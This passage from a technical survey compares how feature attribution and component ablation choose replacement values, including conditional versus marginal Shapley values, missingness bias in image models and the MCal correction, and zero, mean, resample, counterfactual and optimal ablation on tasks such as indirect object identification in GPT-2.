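| Zero | $f(1,0) = c$ | $1 - c$ |
| A draw from the marginal distribution | $\tfrac{1}{2}f(1,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}f(1,1) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c)$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - c)$ |
| A draw from the conditional distribution | $f(1,1) = 1$ | $0$ |

The first two scores depend on $c$. If $c$ is 1, the second feature appears useless. If $c$ is −3, the feature's score under zero replacement is 4, four times the output being explained. Nothing in the data favours either value. This is a minimal example of the off-distribution problem. The conditional score avoids it because the second feature must be 1 when the first is 1.

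Real datasets leave far more room of this kind. Frye and colleagues consider $n$ features that depend on only $d$ underlying factors, apart from a little noise. The features must then satisfy $n - d$ constraints, such as $x_1 - x_2 = 0$ here. The left side of each constraint is zero on all the data, so adding any multiple of it to any of the model's $n$ inputs changes the formula but not its predictions on real examples. This gives a family of models with $n(n-d)$ adjustable numbers that behave identically on the data and can behave very differently elsewhere.

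Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved how far this can affect explanations. Take two models $f$ and $f'$, and let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of inputs that can occur in the data. With conditional replacement, their predictions from any subset of features satisfy

$$|F(x,S) - F'(x,S)| \le \max_{z \in \mathcal{X}} |f(z) - f'(z)|$$

With fixed values or marginal draws, the maximum must cover every possible input, including unrealistic ones. In the example, a model with $c = 0$ and a model with $c = 1$ agree on all the data, so their conditional scores must be equal. Their marginal scores for the second feature are 1/2 and 0, respectively, and their scores under zero replacement are 1 and 0.

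Lin and colleagues also found that small changes to the input can affect predictions more under conditional replacement than under the other replacement methods. If two features are nearly identical, a slight change in one shifts the whole range of plausible values for the other.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

So far conditional replacement looks like the better choice, but it has a serious drawback. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x_2$, which ignores the first feature. The set function $u(S)$ at $x = (1,1)$ is then as follows.

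| Features kept | Conditional $u(S)$ | Marginal $u(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ in one row. If we keep only the first feature, conditional replacement infers from $x_1 = 1$ that the second feature is also 1, while marginal replacement draws it at random. The Shapley value of the first feature averages what it adds to nothing and what it adds to the second feature:

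$$\phi_1^{\text{cond}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}) + (1 - 1)\big] = \tfrac{1}{4} \qquad \phi_1^{\text{marg}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0$$

Conditional replacement assigns a credit of 1/4 each to a feature that determines the output and a feature that the model never uses. Marginal replacement assigns all the credit, 1/2, to the feature that determines the output.

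Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example, with the features swapped, to argue that conditional replacement is a mistake. Their argument rests on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Someone who observes that the first feature is 1 can infer that the second is 1 too. Someone who *sets* the first input to 1 learns nothing about the second, because the action breaks the link between them. In the notation of causal inference, where $do$ marks a value that someone has set, the effect of setting the inputs in $S$ is

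$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

which is marginal replacement. It does not matter how age and smoking are related among actual patients. The experimenter is studying a program, and can type any value into any of its inputs.

This argument counts against SHAP's original definition, which used conditional replacement. The paper that introduced SHAP approximated this with marginal draws because they were easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the marginal draws were the right choice, and that researchers trying to make the approximation more conditional were making it worse.

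They also tested both rules on linear models, taking the correct attribution for feature $j$ to be its coefficient times the distance of $x_j$ from its mean. Marginal Shapley values came much closer to this than conditional ones, on both simulated data and smartphone sensor readings. The test is weaker than it appears, because for a linear model that formula is the marginal Shapley value. Anyone who prefers conditional replacement would reject it as the standard of correctness. A linear model also extends to unfamiliar inputs in a simple, known way, so the test doesn't address the main worry about neural networks, that $c$ could be anything.

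### The case for conditional replacement

Covert and colleagues argue from the laws of probability. A classifier's output estimates the probability of a class given all the features, so $F(x, S)$ should estimate the probability of the class given only the features in $S$, and these estimates must be consistent with one another. Suppose that $f$ in the two-feature example is the probability of some class. When both features are 1, $f$ is 1, and the first feature is never 1 without the second, so the probability given only that the first feature is 1 must also be 1. Marginal replacement gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c)$, which contradicts this unless $c = 1$. Covert and colleagues prove that, for a given data distribution, conditional replacement is the only rule that never produces such a contradiction.

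Frye and colleagues add evidence that marginal replacement can give wrong explanations, using synthetic data for which the correct explanation is known. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy copies of one hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features copied the opposite number. An outlier detector learned to identify these points with perfect accuracy. Each is an outlier because its first five features break the pattern, so those features should have the five highest Shapley values. With marginal replacement, this was not so in a quarter of cases when the noise was lowest and in two-thirds when it was highest. Conditional replacement produced far fewer errors.

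This happened because splicing two ordinary points together often produces a point whose features are inconsistent with each other, which is what the detector is designed to flag. The removal procedure was itself creating outliers. Frye and colleagues could sample the conditional distribution exactly because they had defined it themselves, so the experiment shows conditional replacement at its best.

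Their other main test examined whether a developer could hide a network's dependence on a feature. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data. With marginal replacement, the overall Shapley value for sex fell to zero, but with conditional replacement, the scores for the two networks were similar. In the two-feature example, suppose the first feature is sex and the second always matches it. A developer can change $f(x) = x_1$ into $f(x) = x_2$, which brings the marginal score for sex down to zero without changing the decision for any real applicant.

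Whether the new network still "uses" sex depends on what an auditor wants to know. The conditional score is the better guide to whether decisions vary with sex among real applicants, while the marginal score, which is correctly zero here, is the better guide to whether changing the entry for sex on one person's form would change the decision.

This suggests a common way to settle the dispute, by saying that conditional replacement is true to the data and marginal replacement is true to the model. Covert and colleagues come close to this position. They recommend conditional replacement for detecting hidden influences and discovering relationships in the world, but concede that it can make a feature look important when the model does not use it. They allow that a causal approach like Janzing's may be preferable for people who care about how the model computes its predictions. Another result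 from Frye and colleagues supports the claim that conditional replacement is true to the data. On a survey of drug use, they trained a new model on every subset of ten features and measured how much each feature improved accuracy. These measurements agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single fixed model, so those values reflected how well each feature predicts the outcome.

Marginal scores are true to the model in the sense that they reflect everything it computes, including its outputs at points like $(1,0)$, which training did not constrain. This is harmless for $f(x) = x_2$, because we can read the formula and know that $c = 0$ reflects what the model does with its inputs. For a large network, we see only that the output at an off-distribution input was $c$. But the models $f(x) = x_1$ and $f(x) = x_2$ agree on all the data, so no experiment that stays within the data can distinguish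 them. To find out *which* of two matching features a network reads, we have to give it an input where they differ and accept the risk that its output there is an accident of training.

The choice matters much less when the features are only loosely related. For an ordinary model of census income, Covert and colleagues found that marginal draws and approximations to conditional replacement gave fairly similar explanations, while default values and uniform draws gave quite different ones. Frye and colleagues found a drastic difference on data about abalone, a shellfish, where the features include four weights and three lengths that rise and fall together. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are also closely related, so replacement values should matter a great deal for images.

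### Missingness bias

In 2022, Jain and colleagues measured how badly blank patches disturb image classifiers, an effect they called *missingness bias*. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. A convolutional network slides small filters across the whole picture, so it needs a value at every position. A vision transformer cuts the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treats each one as a token, much as a language model treats a word. The researchers blacked out squares for ResNet-50, but for ViT-S they left the tokens out and the remaining tokens kept their position labels.

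Blacking out part of a picture can bias a network's answers as well as remove information. With half of each photograph blacked out at random, ResNet-50's answers were concentrated in a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", whatever the photographs showed. With only a quarter blacked out, the answers that changed were already largely unrelated to the original ones. If the blank patches had only removed information, the network should have made more mistakes, but mistakes related to the picture. Its answers also changed quickly when the least relevant squares were blacked out first, so the loss of important content cannot be the main cause of the changes.

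With various sets of squares blacked out in a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. With the same squares missing, ViT-S classified it as a flatworm or a sea slug. In Li and Janson's terms, the effect on ResNet-50 is spoofing, and here we can tell what the false information was, because scattered black squares look a bit like a crossword.

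Using the average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave results close to those for black. Blurring reduced the bias in ResNet-50 but did not remove it, and very large patches also caused less bias. ViT-S was much less biased than ResNet-50 even when Jain and colleagues blacked out its squares instead of dropping them, and dropping them reduced the bias further. So part of the advantage came from the transformer itself and part from having no replacement value.

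The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different replacement colours and compared the squares it ranked highest. The top squares for any two colours overlapped hardly more than they would in two random rankings, so using black instead of yellow could produce an unrelated explanation of the same prediction. This disagreement cannot arise for ViT-S when tokens are dropped, because there is no colour to choose, though its explanations could still be wrong. Replacement values also distort the tests that researchers use to grade explanations.

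### Correcting the bias at the output

Later work suggests that transformers avoid the off-distribution problem less well than those results implied. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a vision transformer that classifies brain scans. It correctly labels an intact scan "tumor", but switches to "healthy" when black squares cover irrelevant parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible. A doctor who ran occlusion on this network would conclude that the irrelevant parts were evidence of a tumour.

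To measure the bias, they count how often the network predicts each class on intact inputs and on inputs with features removed at random. If $q_k$ and $q'_k$ are the two frequencies for class $k$, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is zero when the frequencies match:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_k q'_k \log \frac{q'_k}{q_k}$$

Their remedy, MCal, corrects the network's logits without changing the network itself. It replaces the logits $z$ for an input with features removed by $Wz + b$, where the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ are learned. MCal fits them to make the corrected logits predict the class that the network gave to the intact input. The fitting problem is convex, so every local optimum is also a global one. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of removed features, since the bias grows as more features are removed.

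They tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. On one of the three image datasets, the bias fell by about 95%, from 0.170 to 0.0088. For scale, suppose a network chooses between two classes equally often on intact inputs. With natural logarithms, a bias of 0.170 means that removal has shifted the split to about 78–22, and 0.0088 means about 57–43. On the same dataset, filling the gaps with the average colour reduced the bias only to 0.097, and altering the transformer to ignore the missing squares, as Jain and colleagues had recommended, reduced it only to 0.150. On one of the tabular datasets, MCal reduced the bias from 0.102 to 0.00002. Training the network further on masked inputs did better than MCal on the brain scans.

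Sridhar and colleagues infer that missingness bias is often a superficial fault in a network's outputs, whereas others had assumed it was a deep fault in the internal representations. The improvement is large for such a simple correction, but the measure is lenient, because a program that ignored its input and guessed each class at the usual rate would show no bias at all. It is somewhat reassuring that the corrected models were also more accurate at every level of removal, and that on the brain scans the features LIME and SHAP ranked highest did more to preserve the original prediction.

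MCal's target is also a problem, because MCal learns to recover the original answer from the damaged input even when the removal covered the tumour. To the extent that it succeeds, the tumour's score will be too low. The resulting explanation also describes the network together with its correction, a combination that a hospital may not have installed.

The evidence so far also comes from tasks with relatively few classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, $W$ and $b$ would have 1,001,000 parameters in total. Sridhar and colleagues warn that a correction this large can overfit, and suggest a simpler $W$ that rescales each logit separately. They note that nobody yet knows how the bias depends on the variety of the data and the design of the network.

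### Switching off what lies behind the patch

An experimenter can't drop tokens from a convolutional network, but can try to get the same effect by changing its activations. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) give the network the original photograph and a mask, a grid with 0s over the region to be removed and 1s elsewhere. As the network runs, their method zeroes the activations that correspond to that region, layer after layer.

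The difficulty is in knowing which activations those are, because each one depends on a small window of the layer before. For every activation, the method computes the fraction of its window that the mask leaves in place. If $M$ is the current mask and $P$ is the set of positions in the window, the mask for the next layer is

$$M' = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \dfrac{1}{|P|} \displaystyle\sum_{p \in P} M_p > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

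and the method multiplies the layer's activations by $M'$ before the next convolution. With the threshold $\tau$ at 0, the setting in all their experiments, it switches off an activation only if its entire window lies in the removed region. Ordinary occlusion has no such step. A black square still produces activations in the first layer if that layer adds constants, and later layers process them like any others.

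When a window straddles the edge of the removed region, no setting of $\tau$ cleanly separates what came from each side. Chanchal and colleagues call these cases leaks, and scattered masks produce many of them. The formula also implies that with $\tau = 0$, any window that touches the visible part of the picture stays on. Each convolution with a 3-by-3 window therefore shrinks the removed region by one position on every side, and a small hole will close completely after a few layers.

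The tests of Activation-Deactivation used three convolutional networks and 150 pictures from each of four image collections. For each picture, a search tool looked for a small set of pixels that was enough to keep the network's answer, with the other pixels either handled by Activation-Deactivation or replaced with one of four fixed colours. Each set was then pasted onto 100 plain backgrounds to measure how often the network still gave the original answer. Pixels found with Activation-Deactivation usually kept that answer most often, with improvements of up to 62.5%, though some results at low confidence levels were mixed. No fixed colour was best throughout. On backgrounds taken from photographs of other classes, Activation-Deactivation's success rate was only about 20%, even for the explanations with the highest confidence.

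Part of the advantage may come from the size of the pixel sets. Activation-Deactivation nearly always produced larger sets than the best fixed colour did, by up to 19.5%, and a larger piece of a photograph should be easier to recognize on any background.

Chanchal and colleagues say that their method solves both the off-distribution problem and the problem of choosing a replacement value. They prove that the modified network gives exactly the same outputs as the original when nothing is masked, but the proof doesn't cover masked inputs. The method still uses a replacement value, zero, but applies it to activations instead of pixels. Convolutional networks may tolerate this, because most of them surround each layer with a border of zeros so that the filters can reach the edge of the picture. During training, their filters were therefore regularly applied to zeros beside ordinary activations,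 but only at the border, whereas masking can put zeros in the middle of the image.

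## What should stand in for a deleted activation?

Convolutional layers often process zeros during training because zero padding surrounds their inputs. Few other components are trained on zeros this way, so an experimenter who deletes an attention head has to choose its replacement value more carefully.

### What each replacement deletes and keeps

$M_A(x, a)$ is the output of model $M$ on input $x$ when component $A$ takes the value $a$ instead of $A(x)$. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) lists four common choices of $a$, and Li and Janson add a fifth, *counterfactual ablation*, which takes the value from a matched input. It helps to write an activation as $A(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is the component's average over some reference data and $\delta(x)$ is its deviation from that average on this input.

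| Method | Output after ablation | What it deletes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $M_A(x, 0)$ | Both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$ | Nothing |
| Mean | $M_A(x, \mu)$ | $\delta(x)$ | The average |
| Resample | $M_A(x, A(X'))$ | The link between the activation and $x$ | The usual range of values |
| Gaussian noise | $M_A(x, A(x + \varepsilon))$ | Whatever the noise drowns out | The rest of $A(x)$ |
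| Counterfactual | $M_A(x, A(\pi(x)))$ | What differs between $x$ and $\pi(x)$ | What $x$ and $\pi(x)$ share |

Here $X'$ is another input drawn at random from the reference data, $\varepsilon$ is random noise added to the embeddings of some tokens, and $\pi$ is a rule that turns each input into a similar one with a few tokens changed. (Some researchers add the noise to the component's own value instead.)

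Mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the reference data. Suppose a head raises the scores of all names by the same amount in every IOI sentence. If the reference data are IOI sentences, this contribution is part of $\mu$, so both methods leave it in place and the head appears to do nothing. Zero ablation would remove it, and so would mean ablation with ordinary text as the reference data, because the next word in ordinary text usually isn't a name.

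*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when developers train a language model to reason, uses this split to explain why its results depended on the replacement method. When the paper replaced heads with a reference mean, performance fell from about 60 to about 50 both for a set of heads tied to reasoning and for a set from the original model, so the test hardly distinguished the two sets. The main experiments replace heads with zeros, and the paper treats a large drop only as evidence that the network needs the heads when their entire output, including its average, is removed.

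The average can also leak information about individual inputs. Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each token position, but IOI sentences differ in length and only the longest reach the last positions. If only one sentence reaches a position, the mean there is that sentence's own activation. Li and Janson therefore pool the later positions when computing the mean.

If $\mu$ is close to zero, it hardly matters whether the experimenter uses zero or the mean. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, plotted the values of individual numbers in the outputs of attention heads and found that most were spread roughly evenly around zero, with a minority centred elsewhere. This may be why the choice made little difference to the five maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing them cut the GSM8K score by 40.6 points and mean ablation cut it by 36.3,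 a gap well within the margin of error that *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports. In *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, however, the head that seemed to drive one direction in a model's activations changed with the method. That post covers only one direction in one layer, but the averages of a few heads are enough to change which head seems responsible.

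### The case for resampling

The best-known argument against zero and mean ablation comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which introduced a way to test hypotheses about a network by swapping activations between inputs. *Causal Scrubbing* argues that "this component doesn't matter" should mean that the network may depend on the component's usual range of values, but not on anything those values convey about the current input. It can't mean that the network never uses the component's output, because replacing that output with enormous numbers would wreck almost any network. Resampling directly tests whether the network depends on what the values convey about the input, because it keeps their usual range but breaks their link to the input.

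One of Redwood Research's three objections to replacing an activation with zero or its mean is that this takes the network off-distribution in an unprincipled way. For example, if two neurons' values always lie on a ring, their mean is at the centre of the ring, where no real activation falls.

They can also change measured performance unpredictably. Suppose a network that estimates house prices happens to give higher estimates when one component is held at its mean, a state in which training never constrained the network's output. Mean ablation will then improve accuracy on houses the network usually undervalues and reduce it on houses it overvalues, even if the component carries no useful information about either.

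The last objection to zeros and means is that they remove variation the network may rely on. A network trained with parts switched off at random could learn to use a backup whenever a component outputs zero. Zeroing the component would then barely reduce performance, and an experimenter would conclude that the component was unused. Resampling would not trigger the backup, so the drop in performance would be measurable.

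McGrath and colleagues also consider resampling probably the most principled choice, since every replacement is a value that the component really takes. They point out that it differs from mean ablation in what it averages. Mean ablation averages the activations and runs the network once, while resampling runs the network many times and averages the effects:

$$M_A\big(x, \mathbb{E}[A(X')]\big) \quad \text{versus} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[M_A(x, A(X'))\big]$$

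The two agree if the rest of the network is linear in the component's value, but in general they don't. Resampling needs more computation because a single draw is unreliable. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation and found that the effect varied substantially between prompts.

These are good reasons to distrust zeros and means, but resampling can also take the network off-distribution. Each resampled value is natural, but its combination with the rest of the network's state may not be, as when input features are replaced with draws from their marginal distributions. A resampled activation also carries specific information about the wrong input, which a zero usually doesn't.

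Pochinkov and colleagues compared the damage from each method by ablating random sets of activations in four transformers. When half were ablated in the language model Mistral 7B, the accuracy of its next-token predictions fell from 60% to 48% with zeros and 50% with means, but to between 18% and 27% with resampling. This comparison puts resampling at a disadvantage, because the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text instead of ordinary examples. But in RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, activations from random tokens gave the lowest loss of any method once 90% of the activations had been ablated.

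### Why a plausible activation removes nothing

Conditional replacement, the remedy for unnatural combinations of input features, fails inside a network. For component $A_i$ it would mean drawing a replacement that fits all the other activations, $A_{-i}$:

$$\tilde{A}_i \sim A_i \mid A_{-i}$$

For neurons in the same layer, such a draw nearly restores the original value. For an attention head, it restores the value exactly, because the head's output is a fixed function $h$ of the residual stream it reads. Given that stream, the only possible value is $h(A_{-i}(x)) = A_i(x)$, so the network's output doesn't change. Every head would therefore get a score of zero, including those the network needs.

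An experimenter could condition the replacement on a few facts about the input instead of on every other activation. Counterfactual prompts do roughly this. For IOI, Li and Janson follow Wang and colleagues in replacing the names with random others, for example changing Alice and Bob to Charlie and David, while keeping the template, place and object. Most of the information in each activation stays the same, so the replacement fits the rest of the network's state better than a value from an unrelated sentence would.

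Which components the experiment can find now depends on how the second prompt differs from the first. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". If the second prompt names the Louvre instead, the experiment locates components that handle the landmark. If the second prompt is an Italian translation, it locates components that respond to the language and may miss those that recall the fact. Similarly, swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a question about which country someone leads will miss any component that encodes only that the answer is a country.

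### Noise against matched prompts

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested whether it matters how the corrupted prompt is made. They either substituted a matched prompt or, as in the original work on causal tracing, added Gaussian noise about three times as large as the usual spread of token embeddings. In both cases they patched activations from the clean prompt into the corrupted run.

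On factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", using noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. The peak was in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, suggesting that the model recalls facts there. With matched prompts, the peak almost disappeared. Across the settings tested, it was two to five times higher with noise. But noise doesn't always exaggerate the effect. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, matched prompts gave the sharper result.

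On IOI they corrupted the repeated name, either by adding noise to its embedding or by changing it to the other name, which produces another valid IOI sentence. The two methods identified different sets of heads on every performance measure they used. One head, L0H10, normally helps by detecting that a name has occurred twice, but with noise it appeared to hurt performance. It reads the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared.

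Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network off-distribution, and looked for signs of this in the name movers. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. On matched prompts, the pattern was the same, but with the names swapped. Under noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. This split is weaker evidence of being off-distribution than it looks, because a network that had only lost track of which name was repeated should also divide its attention.

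A repair experiment gives better evidence. A group of earlier heads largely controls the name movers. When Zhang and Nanda restored that group's clean activations in runs on the matched prompts, the logit difference recovered completely (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery). With noise instead of matched prompts, the same repair brought it only to 0.49, so the noise had evidently disturbed the name movers in some other way as well. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, but they recommend matched prompts wherever they can be constructed.

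Noise is also hard to calibrate. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that if the noise is only slightly weaker than in the original work, a model can still recover the right answer because the information was not removed. Redwood Research adds that noise may have no effect on an activation much larger than the noise.

Matched prompts also have limits. Even if both prompts are ordinary, a run that combines their activations may not be. The results also depend on which tokens are corrupted. Corrupting the repeated name missed most of the three name movers, while corrupting the other two names revealed all of them with almost every technique. Many tasks also have no good pairs of prompts. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and the same sentence with "not" inserted. The extra word shifts every later token by one place, so the experimenter would replace the activation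 at "city" with one from "a". The order of two instructions and the spelling of a word cause similar problems.

### The constant that does the least harm

Li and Janson's own method, *optimal ablation*, needs no matched prompts. They start by asking how well the model could have performed on a task without component $A$. If two ablations both remove everything that $A$ conveys about the input, but one hurts performance more, the missing information can't explain the extra harm. So the least harmful ablation should come closest to measuring the effect of losing that information alone.

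To make this precise, they measure harm by the *ablation loss gap*. For a replacement value $a$ and inputs $X$ drawn from the task's data, the loss is

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's predictions and the ablated model's. The full model has zero loss by this measure, so $g(a)$ is also the gap. Using the full model's predictions as the target, and not the correct answers, means that no ablation can appear to improve the model. It also keeps the focus on what the network does, mistakes included.

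The gap includes both the harm from deletion and the harm from spoofing, which a small example can separate. Suppose a network chooses between two answers and relies entirely on one component, which is $+1$ for 90% of inputs and $-1$ for the rest. The network gives the first answer a probability of 99% when the component is $+1$ and 1% when it is $-1$. In between, the log-odds are proportional to the component's value.

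| Replacement | Value | Probability of the first answer | Average loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 50% | 0.64 |
| Mean | 0.8 | 98% | 0.37 |
| Resample | $+1$ or $-1$ | 99% or 1% | 0.81 |
| Optimal | 0.46 | 89% | 0.29 |

None of these replacements carries information about the current input, but the largest gap is almost three times the smallest. Resampling produces the largest gap because it makes the network confident in the wrong answer in 18% of cases. The mean is too close to $+1$ and makes the network overconfident. The best constant makes the network give each answer its average probability.

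In any total ablation, the replacement value $R$, fixed or random, is independent of the input $X$. Optimal ablation is the total ablation that uses the constant with the smallest loss:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a)$$

Li and Janson prove that no total ablation has a smaller gap. Any total ablation draws a value of $R$ and then runs the network on a random input. Because $R$ is independent of $X$, the average loss when $R$ equals some value $a$ is just $g(a)$. The gap is therefore an average of values of $g$, and an average can't be below the minimum:

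$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_R\big[g(R)\big] \;\ge\; \min_a g(a) = g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

The proof requires $R$ to be independent of the input. Otherwise, different values of $R$ would occur with different distributions of inputs, and the average loss when $R = a$ would no longer be $g(a)$. The result therefore doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because $A(\pi(x))$ depends on $x$ through everything the two prompts share.

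Mean ablation is a special case. The best constant $a^*$ is the mean if the loss is squared error and the network's output is linear in the component's value, with coefficients that are independent of that value. Neither condition usually holds in a language model. In the example above, the best constant was 0.46, while the mean was 0.8.

There is no formula for $a^*$ in a real network. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce the loss. The search may stop short of the true minimum, so a measured gap is an upper limit on the optimal gap.

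### Results on indirect object identification

Li and Janson compared six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, ablating each of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers in turn. In the table, "counterfactual mean" replaces a component's output with its average over the altered sentences. The last column gives the correlation between each method's ranking of the components and the ranking by counterfactual ablation.

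| Method | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, a better replacement value would have avoided about 89% of the harm from zero ablation, about two-thirds of the harm from mean ablation and more than four-fifths of the harm from resampling, without giving the network any more information about the input. Under Li and Janson's definitions, all of this avoidable harm is spoofing. If so, most of what these methods measured on IOI was the effect of a bad replacement value.

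The rankings changed less than the sizes. Mean ablation already agreed fairly well with counterfactual ablation, and zero ablation was the outlier. A researcher who only wants a list of the most important heads gains something from optimal ablation, but gains more by abandoning zero ablation. The agreement is reassuring only to the extent that counterfactual ablation is a good standard. Li and Janson consider it the best of the earlier methods because its replacements conflict least with the rest of the network.

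Counterfactual and optimal ablation give nearly equal gaps for the median component, but the average gap is more than eight times as large under counterfactual ablation, so a minority of components must account for the difference. One likely reason is that a counterfactual prompt contains a particular wrong name. A component that carries the answer will then push the network's output towards "David", while a constant can avoid favouring any name.

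Li and Janson also used an optimal constant in place of noise to hide the subject of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. They fitted the constant on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. The full model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Noise reduced this to 12.3% and the constant to 8.7%. The constant carries no information about which subject it replaced, so the noise was probably letting some through. They then restored the attention layers, five at a time, at the last token. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered only 1.7% on average. With noise, the highest figure was 20.2%, and the same middle layers appeared to recover 7.0%. The constant showed a clearer difference between layers, though nobody knows independently where the model stores these facts.

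### Is the least harm the right measure?

A constant can carry information about the task, though not about the current input. In the two-answer example, the optimal constant, which the experimenter tuned on the task's own data, gives the network the base rate of the first answer, which is right about 89% of the time. If the component were $+1$ for 99.9% of inputs, the optimal gap would be close to zero, even though the component alone decides the answer.

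Whether this is a fault depends on what importance means. In the example, the optimal gap equals the mutual information between the component and the network's answer, the standard measure of how much you can learn about one from the other. A component that hardly ever changes carries little information about the answer. This supports Li and Janson's view of the gap as a measure of information. It also means that we learn little from the gap about rare inputs, which may matter most in a safety test.

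In a real network the constant has far more freedom than the single number in the example. An attention head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers for each token, so gradient descent can adjust 64 numbers in the constant that replaces it. The constant might not only encourage hedging but also switch on some other computation that solves the task. Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation "may elicit mechanisms that were not previously used". They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a network that kept many dormant mechanisms would be wasting capacity. That argument is not very strong, because language models do keep such spare mechanisms. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, later layers made up for roughly 70% of the effect of ablating a middle attention layer, even though the model was trained without dropout (switching parts off at random).

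Li and Janson also acknowledge that some spoofing can remain. If a component always conveys something definite, there may be no value that means "unknown", in which case even the best constant will mislead the network. The method also does not keep the network on-distribution. The value 0.46 never occurs in the example, and optimal ablation selects it only because it does little harm.

The deeper disagreement is over whether to measure the least harm or the typical harm. A pilot with no altimeter can assume the usual cruising height, but a pilot whose altimeter shows another flight's height is in much more danger. Optimal ablation measures something like the first pilot's loss, and resampling something like the second's. Li and Janson treat the difference as error, but it also reflects how much the network relies on the component when the component is wrong. Resampling is therefore the better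 choice for finding out what a faulty signal would do, while the optimal constant is better for measuring how much the network gains from the signal.

Pochinkov and colleagues use a third option, the *most common* value. They too divide the harm into lost information and "noise" from leaving the distribution, and they assume that a component stays at a default value until something relevant appears in the input. Their method, peak ablation, sorts a component's values into narrow bins and uses the middle of the fullest one. With half the activations ablated in Mistral 7B, accuracy was 51%, slightly better than with means or zeros. In a vision transformer the three methods were indistinguishable. The most common value is easy to compute and doesn't depend on performance, so it can't encode a tuned answer, but it will do more harm than the optimal constant whenever the two differ.

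No total ablation has a smaller gap than the optimal one, so a small gap under zeros, means or resampling guarantees a small optimal gap on the same data. Researchers who find a small gap with one of these methods therefore don't need to search for a better constant. The search is worthwhile when the gap is large, because only then could a poor replacement value be responsible.

### What researchers use now

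Li and Janson presented optimal ablation at NeurIPS 2024, and it soon became a standard entry in lists of methods. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes it alongside zero and mean ablation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists optimized values, the performance measure and the reference data among the choices that can change a result, and notes that papers often leave such choices implicit.

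Several recent papers mention optimal ablation without using it. *Thinking Sparks!* leaves it for future work, along with resample ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes it but uses zeros and means. One likely reason is the extra computation. Zeros need no preparation and means need one pass over the data, but an optimal constant needs a separate search for every component and every task. The constants also change when other components are ablated, which rules out search procedures that test thousands of combinations individually.

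Researchers do not always want the replacement that does the least harm to a single component. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* uses zeros instead of means because zeros usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* argues that the type of ablation defines the task a circuit has to perform.

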